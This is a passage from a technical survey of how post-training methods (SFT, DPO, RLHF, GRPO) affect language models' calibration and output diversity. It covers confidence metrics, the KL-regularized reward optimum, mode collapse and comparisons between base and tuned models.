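| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models, but they also gave many more confident answers that were right. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the base models got 96% to 97% right and the tuned models got 74% to 89% right. This drop is serious for anyone who uses a 95% threshold to decide which answers to trust, though it is smaller than the raw error counts suggest.

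Part of the rise in ECE comes from lower accuracy, which wasn't a factor in the MMLU results. Mistral-Nemo's average confidence rose from roughly 58% to roughly 74% while its accuracy fell by ten points, so the drop in accuracy accounts for about 40% of the increase in the gap between them. The confidence measure may also contribute to the rise in ECE. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.98 and 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of 0.48, but the geometric mean is 0.78. Predictable words raise the mean, so a model that wraps its answers in stock phrases will look more confident than one that gives only a name.

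Huang and colleagues also ran three of the tuned models without the chat template. These still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the effect. Their counts only partly support this. For Llama 3 8B, the base model made 18 confident errors, while the tuned model made 108 without the template and 637 with it, so removing the template eliminated 85% of the increase. It eliminated 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. The template mattered much less on MMLU, perhaps because a model that has to answer with one letter can't change its phrasing.

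A poorly calibrated model's confidence can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81 for five tuned models on seven tasks, though the models' ECEs were mostly high. But when Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how much repeated samples differed in meaning, the AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones.

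The two measures could disagree because the studies used different questions, but they could also disagree on the same questions. Suppose a tuned model assigns a probability of 99.9% to each answer it gets right and 99% to each answer it gets wrong. These probabilities separate right from wrong perfectly, yet ten samples will usually be identical in both cases. The probabilities can therefore retain information that the samples lose, which is why raising the temperature or asking the model to state its confidence can restore some calibration.

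### Calibration without training for it

Developers don't train base models to know how often their answers are right. Cross-entropy still gives a direct reason to expect calibration on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token and the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities. That reason doesn't apply to open questions, because the model never outputs a probability for the answer itself. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated on these questions too and proposed an explanation.

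Each model got five worked examples and then answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. Its confidence was the percentage of answers that shared the most common meaning, so if 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, its confidence was 70%.

Now suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. There is then an easy way to lower its loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by 6/7, which lowers their total from 70% to 60%, and multiply the probability of everything else by 4/3, which raises that total from 30% to 40%. In the 60% of cases where the top answer is correct, the loss rises by log(7/6) = 0.154. In the other 40% it falls by log(4/3) = 0.288. On average the loss changes by

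0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the adjusted model predicts the answers better. It doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, and it makes the same adjustment whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this works in both directions. If a model is miscalibrated, some adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, and if no such adjustment lowers its loss, it is calibrated. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when these adjustments could gain it very little.

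The second step assumes that a base model has already made any improvement that is easy to learn, which is plausible because pretraining pushes the loss down for a long time. The assumption allows the loss to be far above its minimum, as long as the remaining improvements are hard to find. A related result has been proved for simpler settings, but not for language models trained in the usual way.

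### Why the model has to foresee its answer

A language model can't change the probability of an answer directly, only the probabilities of single tokens, so to learn this adjustment it needs some estimate, before writing anything, of which answers each opening is likely to lead to. Suppose half of its replies begin with "It's" and half with "The". Of the replies that begin with "It's", 90% go on to name Paris, and of those that begin with "The", 50% do, for a total of 70%. To bring the total down to 60% in the way described above, the model must change the probabilities of "It's" and "The" from 50/50 to about 45/55, because "It's" leads to Paris more often.

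Calibration should therefore appear when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can make the adjustment if it has access to these predictions, but it is again an assumption that training finds this addition.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the condition with Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They added a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, to each model and trained it to output the model's distribution of final answers immediately after the question. The models whose adapters predicted this distribution best were also the best calibrated. The experiment could have contradicted the theory, and the result matched its prediction, but a correlation across models and answer styles doesn't prove that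 foresight causes the calibration.

More than 650 experiments tested three predictions of the theory on four sets of questions, two in mathematics and two on facts. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or in a sentence. Size made little difference. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were often wrong, but their confidence was correspondingly low. This fits the theory, which requires a model to be able to predict its own answers but doesn't require it to know a lot.

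The second was that post-training could break calibration. RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't use a proper loss on the model's outputs, so the argument from easy improvements no longer applies. There is then no reason to expect calibration after these methods, though they don't necessarily cause miscalibration. Many of the tuned models were in fact miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

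The third was that calibration would suffer when a model reasons step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought). On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work. Base models that were calibrated when they answered at once became underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the same result and that result is right nearly every time, the confidence is 60% and the accuracy is close to 100%. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

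The base models had no post-training, but changing how they answered was enough to make them miscalibrated. A model trained only to predict text can be miscalibrated about its final answers, so we can't conclude from miscalibration alone that a tuned model has stopped being a predictor.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning compared

If the loss function affects calibration, SFT should do less harm than DPO, because SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models tuned from it, one with SFT alone and one with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

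Xie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They started from one tuned model, Qwen3-4B, and trained it separately on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT lowered the average ECE on the seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88. DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Since the data were the same, the difference must come from the methods.

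DPO is slightly confusing because its loss is also a kind of cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues point out that it fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, not the probability that the model should produce either one. For a single pair of answers, the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens, however large the gap is. Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes over the same data. Its ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Developers don't normally make ten passes, so this result shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a typical DPO run.

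SFT can harm calibration, though. He and colleagues tested checkpoints from several stages of post-training and found that every stage, including SFT, raised the models' confidence on MMLU, whether or not their accuracy rose. A proper loss favours calibration only on the kind of text in the training data. Xie and colleagues took their SFT data from the same seven tasks they tested the model on, so the training rewarded accurate confidence on those tasks. Ordinary SFT data contain chat answers on many subjects. A model could predict such answers well and still be overconfident on exam questions, just as a model can copy a narrow set of stories accurately and end up with little variety.

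### Rewards for sounding sure and for guessing

A reward model reads only the text of an answer, so it can't directly reward or penalize the language model's internal probabilities, but it can reward confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer, and added a line with a made-up confidence score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

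Leng and colleagues first gave a reward model called ArmoRM two copies of the same answer that differed only in their confidence score. When the answer was the better one of its pair, ArmoRM gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy in 2,884 cases and to the low-confidence copy in 89. High confidence could be appropriate for a good answer, but ArmoRM also rewarded it more for the worse answers, in 2,598 cases against 374. Leng and colleagues then put a low confidence score on the better answer and a high one on the worse answer. ArmoRM gave the worse answer the higher reward 59% of the time, up from 8% without any confidence scores.

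The bias was much weaker in a second model, which was trained with DPO and used as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with those of its starting model. It gave the high score a higher reward about 60% of the time, whether the answer was good or bad. The strength of the bias therefore varies between reward models, and two models are too few to show what is typical.

A bias in the reward model matters only if the language model learns from it. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, before and after preference training. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while the models trained further with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones. Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to give more reward for high confidence ratings on good answers and low ratings on bad ones. On GSM8K, a Llama 3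 model trained by RLHF with this reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower than one trained with ordinary RLHF, and slightly higher accuracy. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias was one cause of the poor calibration.

All of this concerns the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from the confidence implied by its samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply was overconfident in its wording, because it stated a wrong date as fact. But the different dates show that the model's probability was spread out, so its distribution was not overconfident, as far as three samples can show.

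Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, so a model scores best if it always guesses. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model is more than 50% sure.

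The same scoring can distort the probabilities. Suppose a model is unsure between three answers, which have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. If it samples them in those proportions, it is calibrated and scores 0.345 on average (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²). If it always gives the first answer, it averages 0.4. A training method that maximizes this score will push the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is right only 40% of the time.

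Kalai and colleagues' argument is theoretical and mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers want high scores. Xie and colleagues' results with GRPO are consistent with it, but nobody has measured how much of the overconfidence in released models comes from this kind of scoring.

### Calibrated to text or to truth

The tests in this section compare a model's confidence with the correct answers, while pretraining compares its probabilities with the text that comes next. A model is calibrated to text if the answers to which it assigns 70% probability come next in the text 70% of the time, and calibrated to truth if those answers are correct 70% of the time.

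Calibration to the text and calibration to the truth coincide when the text reliably states the truth. Over any set of questions, how often the text gives the model's answer and how often that answer is correct can differ by at most the share of questions the text gets wrong. If 3% of the answers in a set of quiz keys are wrong, a model perfectly calibrated to those keys can be at most three percentage points off in its calibration to the truth.

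Base models are probably well calibrated on MMLU largely because exam questions with answers normally come from sources that give the right answers. The worked examples in the prompt are all correct, which is further evidence to the model that it is continuing this sort of text. Its calibration on MMLU is therefore evidence that it matches one kind of text, and wouldn't necessarily carry over to a forum where most people repeat a rumour.

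It also makes the plain-text results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues more informative than their chat-template results. The tuned models saw the same exam text as the base models and had an average ECE of 0.19. On that text, matching the text is nearly the same as matching the truth, so the tuned models no longer matched the text either. Inside a chat template there are no web pages to compare with, so a high ECE shows only that the model's confidence doesn't match the truth.

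The two kinds of calibration differ on other questions. TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, pairs correct answers with false ones that are common in text. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and one of the wrong options is the proverb that you can't. According to OpenAI, the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better at these questions than GPT-3.5, but it improved a great deal after RLHF. Post-training made GPT-4 more truthful on these questions but less calibrated on MMLU. When a tuned model always rejects a common myth, it matches the distribution of text less closely than its base version did, but its answers are more accurate.

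Another result makes more sense for a predictor of text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models how likely an answer was to be correct, placing the same answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is true, but people in written dialogue usually stand by what they have just said, so a model that predicts what a speaker will say next could show this difference. Preference training that rewards sounding sure could also produce it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

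Even a model trained only on true statements, and well calibrated, will produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning the language model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them random false ones, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. With |V| for the number of true ones, the model's rate of false outputs satisfies

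error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each true date has 364 false alternatives. The term δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they occur. For facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who don't appear in the training text, no classifier can tell true statements from false ones, so any classifier's error rate is high. If the model is also calibrated, δ is small and most of its statements about those birthdays must be false. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

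A calibrated model can thus be wrong very often, as long as it gives each wrong answer a low probability. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it gives every date a probability of about 1/365, and almost any date it samples will be false. A model can avoid the bound by always replying "I don't know", but then it no longer matches the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues also mention earlier proofs that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Reducing false statements may therefore require losing some variety, although these proofs concern idealized languages and don't show how much variety a real model would have to lose.

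## Does the RLHF objective itself ask for a narrow distribution?

SFT on narrow data can explain part of the sameness in tuned models. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, and Korbak and colleagues calculate exactly which distribution maximizes it, with and without the KL penalty.

### Reward without a penalty

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward,

Σ p(x) r(x)

where p(x) is the tuned model's probability for text x and r(x) is the text's reward. Suppose one text earns 1.0 and another earns 0.9. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second to the first raises the average by 0.001, and this remains true until the second text has no probability left. The maximum therefore puts everything on the single best text.

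Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the best solution would still be to write the same text every time. They argue that this matters even for a task like translation, where the user wants only one good translation, because the full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's single most likely output is often poor.

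If several texts tie for the highest reward, any division of the probability among them gives the same average reward. Ties are normal when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the case *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that spreads its probability over every correct answer. In this case, the objective favours neither a narrow distribution nor a broad one.

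### Reward with a KL penalty

With the KL penalty, and with b(x) for the starting model's probability, the objective becomes

Σ p(x) [r(x) − β log(p(x)/b(x))]

To check that Korbak and colleagues' formula gives the maximum, call the distribution it describes q:

q(x) = b(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(x) × e^(r(x)/β) over all texts, so that q sums to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(q(x)/b(x)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective in place of r(x), b(x) cancels and what remains is

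β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The KL divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only q maximizes the objective.

Korbak and colleagues illustrate their Bayesian reading with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, e^r is that probability, and q is the starting model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

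Now suppose the base model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and B earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of e^1 = 2.718, which gives B

0.4 × 2.718 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2.718) = 64%

At β = 0.01 the factor is e^10, about 22,000, and B gets 99.99%.

In a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a lead of 0.1 means that people prefer B only 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the odds of B rise by a factor of 1.105, the ratio of 52.5 to 47.5. At β = 0.01, they are multiplied by that factor a hundred times over, as if a hundred independent pieces of evidence all favored B, so a slight preference becomes near certainty.

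Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert mentions a fixed β of 0.05 in one open training library, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable rewards. With such rewards, a correct answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, so β = 0.04 multiplies its odds relative to the wrong one by e^25, or about 72 billion.

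For any two texts, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

q(B)/q(A) = b(B)/b(A) × e^((r(B) − r(A))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is unchanged for any β. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model gives three equally rewarded correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong answers 25% each. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the correct answers and zero for the wrong ones, so it is no narrower among the correct answers than the base model was. This limit is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, and Dymetman proves that no other fully correct distribution is as close to the base model in KL divergence.

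### Undoing the shift

In theory, dividing out the factor e^(r/β) undoes the shift. In the example at β = 0.1, B has 64.4% and A has 35.6%. Dividing B's share by 2.718 gives 23.7%, and 23.7 to 35.6 is the same ratio as 40 to 60.

This works for any β above zero, because every text that the starting model could write keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same fact that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But at β = 0.001, A's probability in the example is about 6 × 10^−44. Nobody would see A in a sample, so keeping its probability above zero doesn't prevent collapse in any useful sense.

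A's share is so small that it would round to zero if stored as a plain probability in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Storing logarithms avoids this but still loses some detail. At β = 0.001, the log odds of B against A are 99.6, of which the reward contributes 100 and the base model −0.4. The nearest numbers in bfloat16 are 99.5 and 100, so the log odds would round to 99.5. Subtracting the reward's 100 would then give A a base-model probability of 62% instead of 60%.

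Errors in the reward do far more damage, because the correction divides them by β. Suppose someone estimates B's lead as 0.11 when it is really 0.10. The correction then gives B 20% instead of 40% at β = 0.01, and 0.003% at β = 0.001. Outsiders rarely have a commercial system's reward model. They could work out the rewards by comparing the tuned model with its starting model, but anyone who has the starting model already has the distribution that the correction is meant to recover.

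Another difficulty is that the reward applies to a whole text, while the network outputs probabilities for the next token. To correct the probability of a first word, one would have to average e^(−r/β) over everything the tuned model might write after it. The largest terms come from low-reward continuations, which the tuned model almost never writes, so ordinary sampling would miss them.

Real training also stops before the optimum, so a correction that assumes the optimum will be wrong. Even a perfect correction would only recover the reference model used in the penalty. In RLHF this is often the SFT model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the variety that Olmo 3's Think line lost during SFT would still be missing. The recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference model during training, so the penalty no longer refers to the original model.

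### Collapse as the correct solution

A model can also collapse because training succeeds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, a perfectly trained model puts most of its probability on one kind of high-reward answer.

They describe two ways this can happen. The first is that a small β turns tiny differences in reward into enormous differences in probability, as in the example above. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's grows by a factor of more than 10^43. The second is that when two correct answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them. If the base model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimum, and lowering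 β doesn't change this.

Only the small-β case explains a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A base model that favours one solution by 15 to 1 does not meet this definition even before reinforcement learning, and tied rewards leave that ratio unchanged.

When the rewards and the starting probabilities both differ, the two answers become equally likely at one particular strength of the penalty:

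β = difference in reward / difference in log probability

For A and B, the switch happens at β = 0.1/0.405, or about 0.25. B becomes more common than A when β falls below that value. At the switch itself the split is even, so the tuned model would be slightly more varied than the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The rule predicted that the preference between two good regions would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

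Some researchers have hoped to protect variety by reversing the penalty to KL(starting ‖ tuned), known as forward KL, which becomes infinite if the tuned model drops an option altogether. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this changes the optimum to

β × b(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies both formulas to the example with A and B.

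| β | B's probability, usual penalty | B's probability, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| 0.1 | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| 0.04 | 89.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 94.2% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 99.4% |

Both forward and reverse KL penalties allow collapse when β is small, as GX-Chen and colleagues argue, but the direction affects how severe it is. At β = 0.001, forward KL leaves A with 0.6% of the probability, enough to show up in a few hundred samples, while the usual reverse KL penalty leaves it with almost none.

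Training results also suggest that the choice of penalty matters. In the mathematics experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual direction, reverse KL, worked better than forward KL. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and database queries with a penalty computed on samples from the starting model. They report that the models solved more problems on the first attempt and more at least once in many attempts, and they attribute the second gain to the penalty preserving a broad range of solutions.

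GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, called MARA, changes the reward instead. It first picks out the answers whose reward is above some threshold. Among these, it takes the one that the starting model finds most likely as an anchor, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β × (log b(z) − log b(y))

Good answers that are rarer in the starting model get a larger bonus, which is exactly large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. If A and B are both good and β is 0.01, a reward just 0.004 higher for B than for A turns the 60/40 split into an even one.

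GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a small Qwen model that had to output either 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for any valid answer. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up giving only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still used the right format.

The results were less clear for open-ended chat. Ten answers to a prompt included an average of 4.0 distinct kinds for the base model, 3.9 to 4.0 for two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, 4.1 for MARA with the usual penalty, and 4.6 for MARA with forward KL. A reward model not used in training also scored MARA's answers higher. But the embedding distance between answers was 0.19 for both versions of MARA, no better than for the ordinary methods and below the base model's 0.22.

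MARA doesn't restore the base distribution, even when it works perfectly. A base model that predicts text well might give one good answer 90% probability and another 10% because people write the first nine times as often. MARA makes the two equally likely. This adds variety, but the model's outputs no longer reflect how often people write each answer, so a varied model can be further from the distribution of text than a repetitive one.

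### Pressure from the learning rule

In the experiment with 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so by the formula their ratio at the optimum should have stayed the same as in the base model. Yet nearly all ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum can't explain this collapse, so the most likely cause is the way training updates the model.

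Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They consider a model with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each possible answer and follow the gradient of the average reward. The advantage a of an answer is its reward minus the model's current average reward. The ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

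d/dt log(p(A)/p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

The probabilities appear on the right because the model learns more from answers it gives more often. If A and B earn the same reward, they have the same advantage, so A becomes more likely relative to B only because it was more common to begin with, and the gap grows faster as A's probability rises.

The process continues as long as the model makes mistakes, because the advantage of a correct answer is positive only while the average reward is below 1. Suppose a model starts with 30% on A and 20% on B, both correct, and 50% on a wrong answer. A's share of the correct answers is then 60%, and the formula for q would keep it there throughout. Solving the equation shows that the share instead rises to about 83% when the model is right 99% of the time, and to about 93% when it is right 99.9% of the time.

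As Dymetman points out, the average reward is the same however probability is divided among tied answers, so the objective can't explain why training favors one of them. The preference comes from the gradient step, which multiplies each answer's update by its probability. The natural gradient, another standard method, removes this factor and leaves the ratio of tied answers unchanged when each answer has a separate logit. Sinha and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't support their claim that the average-reward objective itself causes the collapse, whatever the optimization algorithm.

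When A's share grows beyond what the starting model gave it, a KL penalty begins to push it back, and at the exact optimum the original ratio returns. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the collapse but argue that developers must tune it carefully. If the penalty's coefficient β is small, the push is weak, and a run may end long before the ratio recovers. This could explain why the 1 and 2 runs collapsed despite their penalties.

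As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch of samples. In their idealized model, each answer's final probability is then proportional to its reward. They compared this method with GRPO plus a KL penalty on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. The share of valid solutions that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. These large gains suggest that a major cause of collapse on these tasks is that frequent answers crowd out rare ones. The method needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer, which is much harder for essays or stories.

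An earlier post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also places the problem in the learning rule. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The model starts at 50/50, and training compares each reward with a running estimate of the usual reward. Choosing "wedding" earns more than the estimate, which raises its probability to 73%. Choosing "party" then earns less than the estimate, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82% and brings the estimate back down. The next "wedding" therefore exceeds the estimate again, and its probability climbs towards 100%, even though its reward stays only 0.5 higher than the reward for "party".

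Turner proposes comparing each reward with the reward estimated for that word. Once the model has learned that "wedding" earns 1, producing the word again causes no further update, and its probability settles at 62%. The resulting distribution is the starting distribution times e^r, the same as Korbak and colleagues' formula with β = 1, but without a KL penalty.

One commenter objected that the swinging estimate comes from an unrealistic learning rate and isn't what causes collapse. The arithmetic supports this. Even if the model compared each reward with the exact average, the reward for "wedding" would exceed that average by 0.5 times the probability of "party", which is positive until that probability reaches zero. Turner's main point still holds, because the same reward can keep pushing the model in the same direction without limit.

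The evidence for the remedy is weak. Einhorn tested it on a tiny network playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The network kept a mix of strategies, but the results differed between trials, and its play may have been drifting towards random. Turner has since written in a footnote to his post that later evidence made him think RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he first believed.

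Dymetman shows that training can miss a varied optimum even with a KL penalty. His toy model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a text is correct if the first digit equals the last. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so the third digit can't depend directly on the first. It can't reproduce the base model's spread over the nine correct texts, but it can easily repeat one digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of its probability was on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% was on 000 alone. Other settings of the same model come much closer to the base model's spread, but they make more errors, which the objective penalizes heavily when β is small.

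Real language models can look back at the whole text, so this particular limit doesn't apply to them, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction. But he also found that when β was small, following the gradient from the base model led to collapse even in a version of the toy model that could represent the optimum exactly.

### Training with no KL penalty

The derivation of q supports the reweighting reading only if developers used a KL penalty and training came close to the optimum. Many recent systems don't meet the first condition. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning. GLM-5 was trained without it, and Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and his colleagues trained the agent TMax, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward,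 so they removed the penalty by setting β to zero.

When β is zero, there is no target distribution q, and all distributions that produce only correct answers are equally good. The learning rule, the starting point and when training stops determine which of them the model approaches. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without the KL penalty makes the policy collapse onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

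An experiment in *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, fits this prediction. Without a penalty, the entropy of a small Gemma 4 model fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps and stayed low. In another run, β started at 0.005 and fell to zero by step 80. Entropy declined more slowly, and accuracy kept improving after accuracy in the first run had levelled off. Even a weak, temporary penalty can therefore change the result of training, although both runs end with the same objective.

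A model trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily move far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues, cited by Lambert, found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the original model in KL divergence, because it learns from the model's own samples. But in *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty was ahead on a visual reasoning test for most of the run, then got worse and scored lower on general benchmarks than a model trained with the penalty.

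Staying close to the base model in KL divergence wouldn't show that the tuned model had kept the base model's odds either. If half of a model's answers are wrong, removing all of them while keeping the odds among the right ones produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Then collapsing a 60/40 split between two right answers to 99/1 adds only 0.46, so a model can lose nearly all the variety among its correct answers while adding less divergence than it took to remove the wrong ones.

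## Are a tuned model's answers a selection from what the base model could write?

The formula for the RLHF optimum implies that tuning only reweights the base model's distribution by reward. If so, tuning selects among texts the base model could already write, and a tuned model's answers should be fairly likely under the base model. Researchers have tested this by comparing the two models' next tokens, giving both models many attempts at the same problems, and sharpening a base model's distribution without training it.

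### What should count as possible

A base model gives every token a probability above zero, so in the strict sense it could write any text. A program that picks tokens at random could too, so this ability doesn't distinguish the base model from random typing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many tries.

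The probability of one exact text isn't a useful measure either. If a model writes 500 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−48, even though it is an ordinary output. A better measure is the total probability of all texts that count as the same result, such as all correct solutions to a problem. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) call a problem accessible if this total is above some threshold ε. The number of samples limits how small ε can be. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, but it could still be 0.1%.

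For reinforcement learning, the number of attempts in training suggests a natural threshold for what the base model "could write". The model learns from its own samples, so training can reward a solution only if the model samples it. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 attempts at a problem that the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving on each attempt. If the tuned model solves it regularly, training must have made the solution more likely indirectly, for example through rewards on easier problems.

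### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned models answer 1,000 requests by always choosing the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. Llama 2 ranked its chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and tuned models with about 7 billion parameters gave similar results.

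Most of the tokens outside the top three related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's most likely token. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less later. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that base and tuned models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain.

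This is good evidence that the tuned models drew their facts from pretraining, but it doesn't show that the base model would have written the same answers, because the base model always saw the tuned model's earlier words, which steered it. In an answer of 200 tokens, about 16 would fall outside the base model's top three choices. If it gave each of those a probability of 1%, those 16 tokens would reduce the probability of the answer by a factor of 10^32. Rankings also can't detect mode collapse, because a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split put the two options in the same order.

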